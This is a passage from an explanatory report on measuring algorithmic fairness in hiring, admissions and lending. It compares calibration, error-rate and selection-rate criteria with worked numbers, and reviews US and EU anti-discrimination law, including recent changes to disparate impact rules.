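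| People with a heads prediction | 60% | 50% |

In Hedden's coin example, the scores are calibrated because each one is the coin's true chance of landing heads. The algorithm violates the other ten criteria, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden argues that these criteria cannot be necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair algorithm can violate them. He defends calibration on the grounds that a miscalibrated score seems to treat people differently because of their group.

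Hedden accepts that failing one of the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not enough to make an algorithm fair. Auditors usually look for such evidence, so error rates remain relevant to an audit even if his conclusion is right.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, while a credit score is based on how other, similar people repaid. They argue that people have some claim to be treated as individuals, and that predictions from other people's data are in tension with this claim. Such predictions may therefore have to meet further conditions, perhaps equalized odds, that would be pointless for coins. The objection shows that conclusions about coins can't simply be carried over to lending, but it takes a separate argument to establish which further conditions apply.

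Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everybody. Suppose 70% of the women and 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 repay their loans, so the score is calibrated by sex. If 100 women have that score, and 45 of the 50 younger women repay but only 25 of the 50 older ones do, the score is much too low for the younger women and much too high for the older ones. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Hu finds the same difficulty in other group criteria, so the argument does not favour them over calibration, but it gives auditors a reason to check combinations of traits where the sample is large enough.

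A hiring example in Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* supports the opposite conclusion from Hedden's coins. Of 500 male and 500 female applicants, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. A committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, whatever their sex. It accepts 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are (27%). An accepted man is therefore much more likely to be qualified than an accepted woman, yet changing an applicant's sex would never change the result. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfair bias in this. Giving every man five extra points would reduce the miscalibration, but it would be odd to say the men were owed them.

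A lender can also use calibrated scores to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to avoid Black borrowers. Black and white applicants in the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with high default rates. If the bank scores applicants by ZIP code alone and ignores its other information about them, the scores are calibrated by race, and the bank can use them to reject nearly all Black applicants, including many it would have approved if it had considered their incomes.

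Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence of fairness, especially since Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training often produces calibration within groups without anyone aiming for it. Failing is more informative. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffend, so a judge who takes the score at face value is harsher on women. To test calibration, they suggest regressing outcomes on the score and group membership. If the coefficient on group membership is close to zero, the score is about equally well calibrated for both groups.

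### Equal error rates and inframarginality

A borrower who is rejected but would have repaid has a complaint even if the lender's scores are calibrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes a version of this complaint from the philosopher David Gray Grant. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict repayment, such as an address in a prosperous area, so those who would repay have trouble showing it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". If it is common in one group, that group's good borrowers are rejected more often, and an auditor would see this as a gap in false negative rates.

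The main objection is that error rates can differ between groups even when a lender holds everyone to the same standard. This can happen when two groups have the base rates from the earlier lending example, 60% and 40%, even if the score is calibrated for both.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom repay | Group B applicants | Of whom repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
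| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |

Suppose the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it sets a single cut-off of 0.5 for both groups. It approves 500 of group A's 600 good borrowers (83%) and 200 of group B's 400 (50%). It also approves 50% of bad borrowers in A and 17% in B. Applicants with the same score get the same decision, but the error rates differ because more of group A's applicants score far above the cut-off and more of group B's score far below it.

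Whether a lender applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people close to the cut-off, but error rates are averages that also include people far from it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of differing score distributions, the policy that is best for each individual violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

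The lender could nearly equalize the error rates by lowering group B's cut-off to 0.3. It would then approve 80% of group B's good borrowers and 47% of the group's bad ones. But 300 people in group B with a score of 0.4 would get loans, while 200 people in group A with the same score would not. Of the 300 who got loans, 180 would default.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the point with diabetes screening. In a national health survey, the rate of diabetes was 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among white Americans. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, including 79% and 67% of those without diabetes. They could screen 75% of each group by using a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. This change would harm members of both groups, because some Asian Americans at relatively high risk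 would miss a useful test and some white Americans would have an unnecessary one.

The medical example makes the objection look slightly stronger than it is. A screening cut-off balances harms and benefits to the same patient, whereas a lender's cut-off protects the lender. An applicant just below it may well want the loan, so moving the cut-off shifts a burden from one party to the other and is not simply wasteful. The objection also takes the score as given. The bank that scores by ZIP code applies a single cut-off to calibrated scores and still discriminates against Black applicants. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose view the encyclopedia also summarizes, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for others.

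Unequal error rates are a reason to investigate. To interpret them, the auditor can test whether the score is calibrated near the cut-off and look for relevant information that the lender held but left out of the model. If the score is calibrated and the lender used everything relevant, the gap mostly reflects the shape of the two groups' risk distributions.

### Demographic parity and distrust of the outcome

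Because demographic parity needs no record of who was qualified, it is most attractive when that record is suspect.

An audit that treats manager ratings as the true outcome can miss bias in the ratings themselves. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do it well. Managers recognize good work by all 50 in group A but by only 35 in group B. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would select 50 people from A and 35 from B. Judged against the ratings, it would be calibrated, with no false positives or false negatives in either group. But it would reject 15 good workers from group B and none from group A. The auditor would see a disparity only in the selection rates, which are 35% for B and 50% for A, an impact ratio of 0.7.

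Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this problem label bias, and it varies a good deal between settings. In criminal justice, researchers usually have to use arrests as a substitute for crimes, and US police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic drug offenders than white ones. Arrests for violent crime seem less distorted, so a developer can reduce the bias by predicting those instead. In lending, a missed payment is close to what the lender cares about. An employer could similarly replace general ratings with a more concrete measure such as sales, though managers can distort sales figures too through how they assign the best territories.

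If the outcome is sound, however, equal selection rates can harm both the institution and the people it selects. In the table of scores, the lender approves 70% of group A at the single cut-off. To approve 70% of group B as well, it would have to add everyone with a score of 0.4 and 100 people with a score of 0.2. Of these 400 borrowers, 140 would repay and 260 would default. The defaults would cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records. Similarly, admitting students who then drop out harms both the school and the students.

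An impact ratio of 0.7 could come from biased ratings or from a real difference between groups in readiness for the job. To tell which, an auditor needs evidence about the ratings themselves, such as work samples that assessors grade without knowing who produced them.

### When a fairness criterion makes both goals worse

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a simulation of college admissions to argue against imposing fairness criteria as rules. A million hypothetical applicants compete for 250,000 places. Applicants in one race group, the target group, have had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers their preparation and test scores. Each applicant has an "academic index", the estimated chance of graduating if admitted, based on test score and race. The admissions committee wants a high total index and many students from the target group, though its members may disagree about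 how to balance the two.

The best policies set a separate cut-off for each group and admit the applicants with the highest index in that group. Raising one cut-off and lowering the other trades academic preparation against diversity. The researchers then imposed five causal criteria, one at a time. These criteria depend on what would have happened if an applicant's race or the college's decision had been different. Whichever criterion they imposed, some other policy would have produced a class that was both better prepared and more diverse.

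One of the five, counterfactual equalized odds, requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. A college with a cut-off for each of two groups has only two numbers to choose, and in general they cannot satisfy three equations, one from the number of places and two from the criterion. The college can comply only by abandoning cut-offs and admitting some applicants ahead of stronger ones from the same group. The same is true of ordinary equalized odds.

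Counterfactual fairness is more drastic, because it can force a college to admit by lottery. It requires that an applicant's chance of admission be the same, on average, as it would have been had the applicant been of a different race, including all the effects of race on schooling and test scores. The highest chance any applicant has must therefore equal the average chance across the test scores that applicant might have had as a member of another race. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is the maximum. If the applicant might have ended up with any test score, everybody must have the same chance.

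The general result does not apply to demographic parity or equal false positive rates, because each adds only one equation, which a pair of cut-offs can sometimes satisfy. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) returned to the same admissions model and found that none of the best policies achieved predictive parity.

These results assume that the college is free to set cut-offs by race, which the US Supreme Court ruled out in 2023 when it barred the explicit consideration of race in admissions. They also assume that committee members agree that more of both goals is better and rank applicants within a group in the same order. The index must correctly predict who in the target group would graduate, because otherwise the policies identified as best are not. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be trivial in a particular college. The argument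 is a good reason not to impose equalized odds automatically, but it does not justify giving up the measurement of error rates.

### Selective labels

An auditor who prefers equal error rates usually cannot compute them. In the earlier example of the lender with groups A and B, the records show that 320 of the 440 people it approved in group B repaid, but not how many of the 560 it rejected would have. The share of good borrowers it approved in group B could therefore be anywhere from 36% (320 of 880), if all 560 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. For group A the range is 52% to 100%. The true figure is 80% in both groups, but the records alone are compatible with a large gap in either direction.

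Error rates calculated only for approved applicants can miss a gap between groups. Suppose a lender tests a new model on its past borrowers, and the model approves 90% of those who repaid in each group (432 of 480 in group A and 288 of 320 in group B). Among rejected applicants who would have repaid, the model would approve 60 of 120 in group A but only 8 of 80 in group B. When both sets of applicants are counted, the approval rates are 82% in group A and 74% in group B, a gap that the test on past borrowers doesn't show.

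*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) found this kind of error in an experiment based on Australian consumer loan applications. The researchers simulated the funding decisions and defaults, so they knew how every application would have turned out. Testing models on funded applicants alone understated the disparities between regions and overstated the accuracy of some models.

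The usual remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes. This works if rejected applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded details, but not if loan officers rejected people for good reasons they never wrote down.

Auditors can also use differences between decision-makers. If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, and one approves 80% of applicants while another approves 60%, the lenient officer's extra loans indicate how applicants the strict officer rejects would have repaid. This comparison provides no information about applicants whom every officer rejects.

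The most direct way to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid is to approve a few of them at random. If the lender gave loans to 56 of the 560 people it rejected in group B, about 8 would repay, which suggests about 80 good borrowers among all 560. But with such a small sample, the estimated share of group B's good borrowers that the lender originally approved would range from roughly 71% to 92%. About 48 of the 56 loans would go bad, so lenders have a reason to keep such trials small.

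Even complete outcome data would cover only people who applied. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the question of whether an audit of a hiring system should consider the firm's own applicants or everyone who applies for similar jobs. People may avoid a firm they expect to reject them, and a firm with that reputation could still have an excellent impact ratio.

### Estimating race from surname and address

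Every group criterion also requires knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, and job applicants often decline to answer, as most did in the pymetrics records. Auditors then estimate race, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the US Census Bureau's figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and on where members of each group live:

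P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the groups must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The two products are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.8/2.2, or 82%.

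The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It also uses national figures, although a particular lender's applicants may not be typical of their neighbourhoods. BISG tends to work better for Hispanic and Asian Americans, many of whom have distinctive surnames, than for Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans. Estimates for Black Americans therefore depend heavily on address, and they are least reliable for those who live in mostly white areas.

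Misclassifying applicants by race can shift an audit's result in either direction. Suppose a lender approves 45% of 1,000 Black applicants and 60% of 2,000 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75. The auditor assigns each applicant to their most likely group and puts 200 Black applicants in the white group and 200 white applicants in the Black group. If the misclassified applicants were approved at the same rates as the rest of their true groups, the measured approval rates are 48% for the Black group and 58.5% for the white group. The measured ratio rises to 0.82, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

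But misclassified people may not be typical. Black applicants in mostly white areas may have higher incomes, and white applicants in mostly Black areas lower ones. If the lender approved 65% of the misclassified Black applicants and 50% of the misclassified white ones, with the same overall rates as before, the measured ratio would be 0.68. The auditor makes the same number of mistakes in both cases and cannot tell which applies without knowing some applicants' actual race.

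An auditor can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to a group, counting the applicant above as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one. Even if the probabilities are accurate, this gives the true gap only when race makes no difference to approval among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If a lender treats Black applicants worse than white neighbours with the same surname, the weights spread the rejections over both groups, and the audit understates the discrimination. Asking a sample of applicants for their race is a better check if those who answer resemble those who do not.

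### Matching the criterion to the setting

An auditor can almost always start with selection rates, because they are available in nearly every setting. Where the recorded outcome is reliable, as in most lending, calibration near the cut-off is the most useful addition. In hiring, a large gap in selection rates deserves more weight than a reassuring result based on unchecked ratings. Error rates matter most where a wrongful rejection does serious harm, but estimating them in all the settings below requires one of the remedies for selective labels, and an honest auditor would report them as a range.

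| Setting and records | What an auditor can compute | Main weakness | Who bears a false negative | Who bears a false positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, with decisions only | Selection rates, impact ratio | No information on who was qualified | A capable applicant, who loses the job | The employer, and a worker who may be dismissed |
| Hiring, with ratings of those hired | Also predictive parity, and calibration above the cut-off | Managers' ratings may be biased | As above | As above |
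| Admission, with results of enrolled students | Selection rates, predictive parity, calibration above the cut-off | Rejected applicants may do well or badly elsewhere for other reasons | An able applicant, who loses the place | A student who may drop out, and the applicant who would have had the place |
| Lending, with repayment of approved loans | Selection rates, predictive parity, calibration above the cut-off | Race is often an estimate | A good borrower, who goes without or pays more elsewhere | The lender, and a borrower whose credit record suffers |

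## What discrimination law requires an audit to measure

US auditors usually start with selection rates because disparate impact claims do too. Disparate impact means a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both in employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lending, and Title VI of the 1964 Act covers universities and other bodies that receive federal money. None of these statutes specifies a fairness criterion, so the measures auditors use come mostly from agencies and courts.

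### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white applicants, and neither was closely related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII prohibits such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, begins its history of the doctrine with *Griggs* and rejects much of what followed.

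In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer then has to justify. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the gap isn't statistically significant.

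Vendors can apply the rule easily because it requires no record of who was qualified. This helps explain why the vendors in Raghavan and colleagues' 2019 review concentrated on selection rates.

The usual significance test is the z-test from the lending example, written here for any two groups:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups had the same chance of selection, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty.

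Suppose a small employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, and a large one selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women.

Small employer: z = (0.50 − 0.35) / √[0.425 × 0.575 × (1/20 + 1/20)] = 0.15 / 0.156 ≈ 0.96

Large employer: z = (0.50 − 0.47) / √[0.485 × 0.515 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)] = 0.03 / 0.0071 ≈ 4.2

| | Small employer | Large employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates, men and women | 50% and 35% | 50% and 47% |
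| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 0.96 | 4.2 |
| Statistically significant | No | Yes |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but selecting one more woman would have brought its ratio to exactly 0.8. With so few applicants, an auditor would do better to use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly. By that test, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The large employer passes the four-fifths rule, yet chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as its own, and selecting women at the men's rate would have added 300 women.

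Courts differ on how to treat cases like the large employer's. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect, and a z of 4.2 is well past that. In 2014 a federal appeals court considered a drug test that more than 99% of Boston's white police officers and more than 98% of its Black officers had passed. The impact ratio was close to 1, but the court held that statistical significance was enough to get the claim past its first stage. The ratio is a poor guide when nearly everybody passes. If 99% of one group and 98% of another pass, the ratio is 0.99, even though the second group fails twice as often.

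An auditor also has to decide which stage of the process to measure. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this favourable overall result was no defence to claims by the people the test had eliminated. An employer that screens applicants with software therefore can't rely on its final hiring figures if the software's recommendations have a low impact ratio.

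The Guidelines also contain a less familiar test of the predictions themselves. An employer with enough data should check whether one group tends to score lower than another without doing the job any worse. A score with this pattern fails strict calibration. The check requires performance records for many people in each group, which most employers don't have.

### From a disparity to a violation

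A low impact ratio doesn't by itself make a selection tool unlawful. Congress wrote a three-step procedure into Title VII in 1991:

1. **Disparity:** the plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. **Business need:** the employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. **Less discriminatory alternative:** if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt another practice that would serve it as well with a smaller disparity.

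Each step requires a different measurement. Suppose a retailer's model selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The impact ratio of 0.70 and a significance test would establish the disparity. To show business need, the retailer could compare the scores of people it hired with their later sales. The plaintiff might then produce a second model that predicts sales equally well but selects 49% of group A and 43% of group B, for a ratio of 0.88. If the retailer refuses to use the second model, it should lose the case.

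No step requires equal error rates or predictive parity, but both can still matter as evidence, for instance if the retailer's model predicts sales well for group A and hardly at all for group B.

Opaque software makes it harder to identify the practice that caused a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify that practice rather than just point to an unbalanced workforce, because it feared that employers would otherwise adopt quotas. Congress kept the requirement in 1991 but let courts treat elements of a decision as a single practice when those elements can't be separated for analysis. An applicant could use this exception to challenge a whole scoring model without knowing which of its inputs caused the disparity.

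Under the Guidelines, an employer can establish business need by showing that scores correlate with performance, that the test samples the actual work, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation requirements for the correlation method, 19 for work samples and 25 for traits, and considers them far too onerous. They are a heavy burden for a small firm, but a vendor that sells one model to hundreds of employers produces statistical records of this kind as part of building the model.

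### Why group-specific cut-offs are risky

An employer that discovers a disparity can't lower the cut-off for the group that does worse. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lender that set a cut-off of 0.5 for one racial group and 0.3 for another would face a disparate treatment claim under ECOA. Several mathematical remedies for unequal error rates are therefore unlawful in hiring and lending.

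An employer can also break the law by discarding test results, as New Haven, Connecticut, did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city had given written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, and all ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment.

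The Supreme Court sided with the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The low pass rates were not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally good alternative. An employer whose audit shows a low impact ratio therefore needs evidence on business need and alternatives before it acts on that ratio.

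The Court gave employers more freedom before a test is given, when they may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. By analogy, a developer who compares several models and picks one with a smaller disparity before anyone has applied is in a safer legal position than one who alters real applicants' scores. But the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent when the Court let stand a ruling for a selective public high school in Virginia. The courts have not settled how far the Office's view applies to choosing between models.

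In university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the explicit use of race as a factor. The Supreme Court found that the racial categories were too crude, that the programmes had no logical end point, and that considering race disadvantaged some applicants competing for limited places. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give them credit for the courage or ability they describe. A university can also compare its admission rates by race, but it can't respond to a gap with a separate cut-off for each group or a model that adds points for race.

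### The federal retreat in employment and education

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal Title VII's three-step procedure, but agencies can stop enforcing it and withdraw their own rules.

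The EEOC has decided to stop investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only remaining Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". The decision matters for rejected applicants because they rarely have the records needed to calculate an impact ratio themselves.

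The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, also asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the agency's approach was constitutional, and the Office answered in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that it was not. It argued mainly that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will balance their results by race, as New Haven tried to do. In the Office's view, disparate impact should therefore serve only to "smoke out" practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination.

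The Office would keep the three steps but make them much harder for plaintiffs. Plaintiffs would need specific proof that the practice caused the disparity. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumptively job-related, and only an arbitrary practice with no plausible link to the job could create liability. An alternative would have to match the employer's practice in effectiveness and cost, and reasonable doubt on either point would favour the employer. If the retailer's second model raised the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.88 but predicted sales very slightly less well, the retailer could keep the original model under the Office's reading.

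The concern about quotas has some basis, since an employer can always improve its impact ratio by hiring to a target. But the Guidelines screen out many small or chance differences, and an employer with a well-validated test has a defence whatever its ratio. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine on that ground, arguing that the legal standard for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The Office's low bar would make that standard much easier to meet, and the standard matters most for software that finds patterns nobody can explain.

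The opinion binds neither courts nor private parties. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, as a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out. The Office also left age discrimination aside because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race, so the opinion does not help an employer whose software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones.

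The EEOC may rescind the Guidelines. In July 2026 it listed their rescission among its planned actions, which Ogletree Deakins describes as a statement of intent and not a change in the law. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, with limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. If the rescission takes effect, employers will lose the official source of the four-fifths rule, but Title VII's three steps will remain. Plaintiffs already rely on significance tests that don't depend on the Guidelines.

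Auditors may also lose data. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to send the EEOC an annual breakdown of their workforce by race and sex. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The figures cover employees, not applicants, so auditors can't calculate an impact ratio from them, but the EEOC has used them to decide where to investigate. State law may still require some employers to collect such data (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*). In October the commission rescinded its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

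Disparate impact law was already weaker for universities. Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, though agencies had long used regulations under it to restrict practices with discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations. On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department, which oversees most universities, has separate Title VI regulations. Even where a regulation still prohibits discriminatory effects, a rejected applicant needs a federal agency to enforce it, and the executive order directs agencies to give such cases low priority.

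### The end of the effects test in credit rules

The rules have changed most clearly in lending. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. Under this test, a lender could violate the law unintentionally if its practice had a disproportionate effect and a less disparate practice would meet its business need as well.

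On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that ECOA does not provide for such a test. The regulation still prohibits proxies, which are neutral inputs that stand in for a protected trait, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. A bank that scored applicants by ZIP code to avoid Black borrowers would still break the law, but a bank that used the same model, with the same rejections, would not violate the revised regulation if it had chosen ZIP codes only because they were cheap to collect.

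The bureau's main reason is the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The bureau reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination only. It decided that aligning the regulation with the statute mattered more than the interests of anyone who had relied on the old reading.

Consumer advocates reply that the Supreme Court found disparate impact liability in similar language in *Griggs*, and that congressional reports on ECOA cited that case with approval. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* adds that Congress amended ECOA repeatedly over five decades without curtailing the effects test. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent borrowers.)

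The legislative history favours the critics, but the text of ECOA is a problem for them. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because that law refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the mindset of the people taking them. ECOA has no equally clear wording about consequences. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so neither the old regulation nor the new one settles what ECOA means.

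The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. Their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), describes the rule as a break with fifty years of consistent authority. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 under the court's timetable.

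Two of the plaintiffs suing the CFPB over its new fair-lending rule, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and expect demand to fall. The old effects test did not require lenders to run audits, but it made them liable for effects they hadn't intended, which gave them a strong reason to test for such effects. American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* overstates the old requirement when it attributes the expected fall to the end of banks' legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias.

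Lenders still have some legal reason to test for disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other loans that finance a home or are secured by one. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims and had not completed the repeal by early summer. Even if it does, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing the claims will stand. Several states, including New York, Massachusetts and California, can also hold lenders liable for disparate impact under their own laws, and New York's financial regulator has written to lenders to remind them of this. A national lender therefore still has reason to test a car loan model, even if federal regulators no longer check for disparate impact.

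### State laws on automated decisions

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required those who build or use high-risk systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

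The replacement covers fields including education, employment and lending. It applies when software materially influences a decision, including by scoring or ranking applicants. An organization must tell people it uses such software. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must also explain the software's role and how to ask for more information. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data, but not the score itself. Where commercially reasonable, the applicant can also request a review by someone with authority to overturn the decision.

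These duties help an individual challenge a mistake, but they don't require anyone to compare groups. For three years, the organization must keep records that demonstrate compliance. The law suggests including version numbers and change logs, which would help an auditor establish which model made a decision, but it does not call for selection rates by race or sex.

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general was still consulting on detailed rules in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations.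 California's privacy rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's law, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. California's employment regulations make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Neither state specifies how to measure bias, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios.

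### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software for recruitment, university admission and credit scoring as high-risk. The duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The official reason is that technical standards and guidelines are not ready, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

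Once the duties apply, a developer will have to examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must represent the people on whom customers will use the system. The developer must also document its metrics for assessing potentially discriminatory impacts, but it can choose which metrics to use.

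That freedom could let the developer of a system like the Danish admission models, which did well on calibration but not on error rates, report only the calibration results and appear to have little to explain. Standards bodies or regulators may narrow the choice before December 2027.

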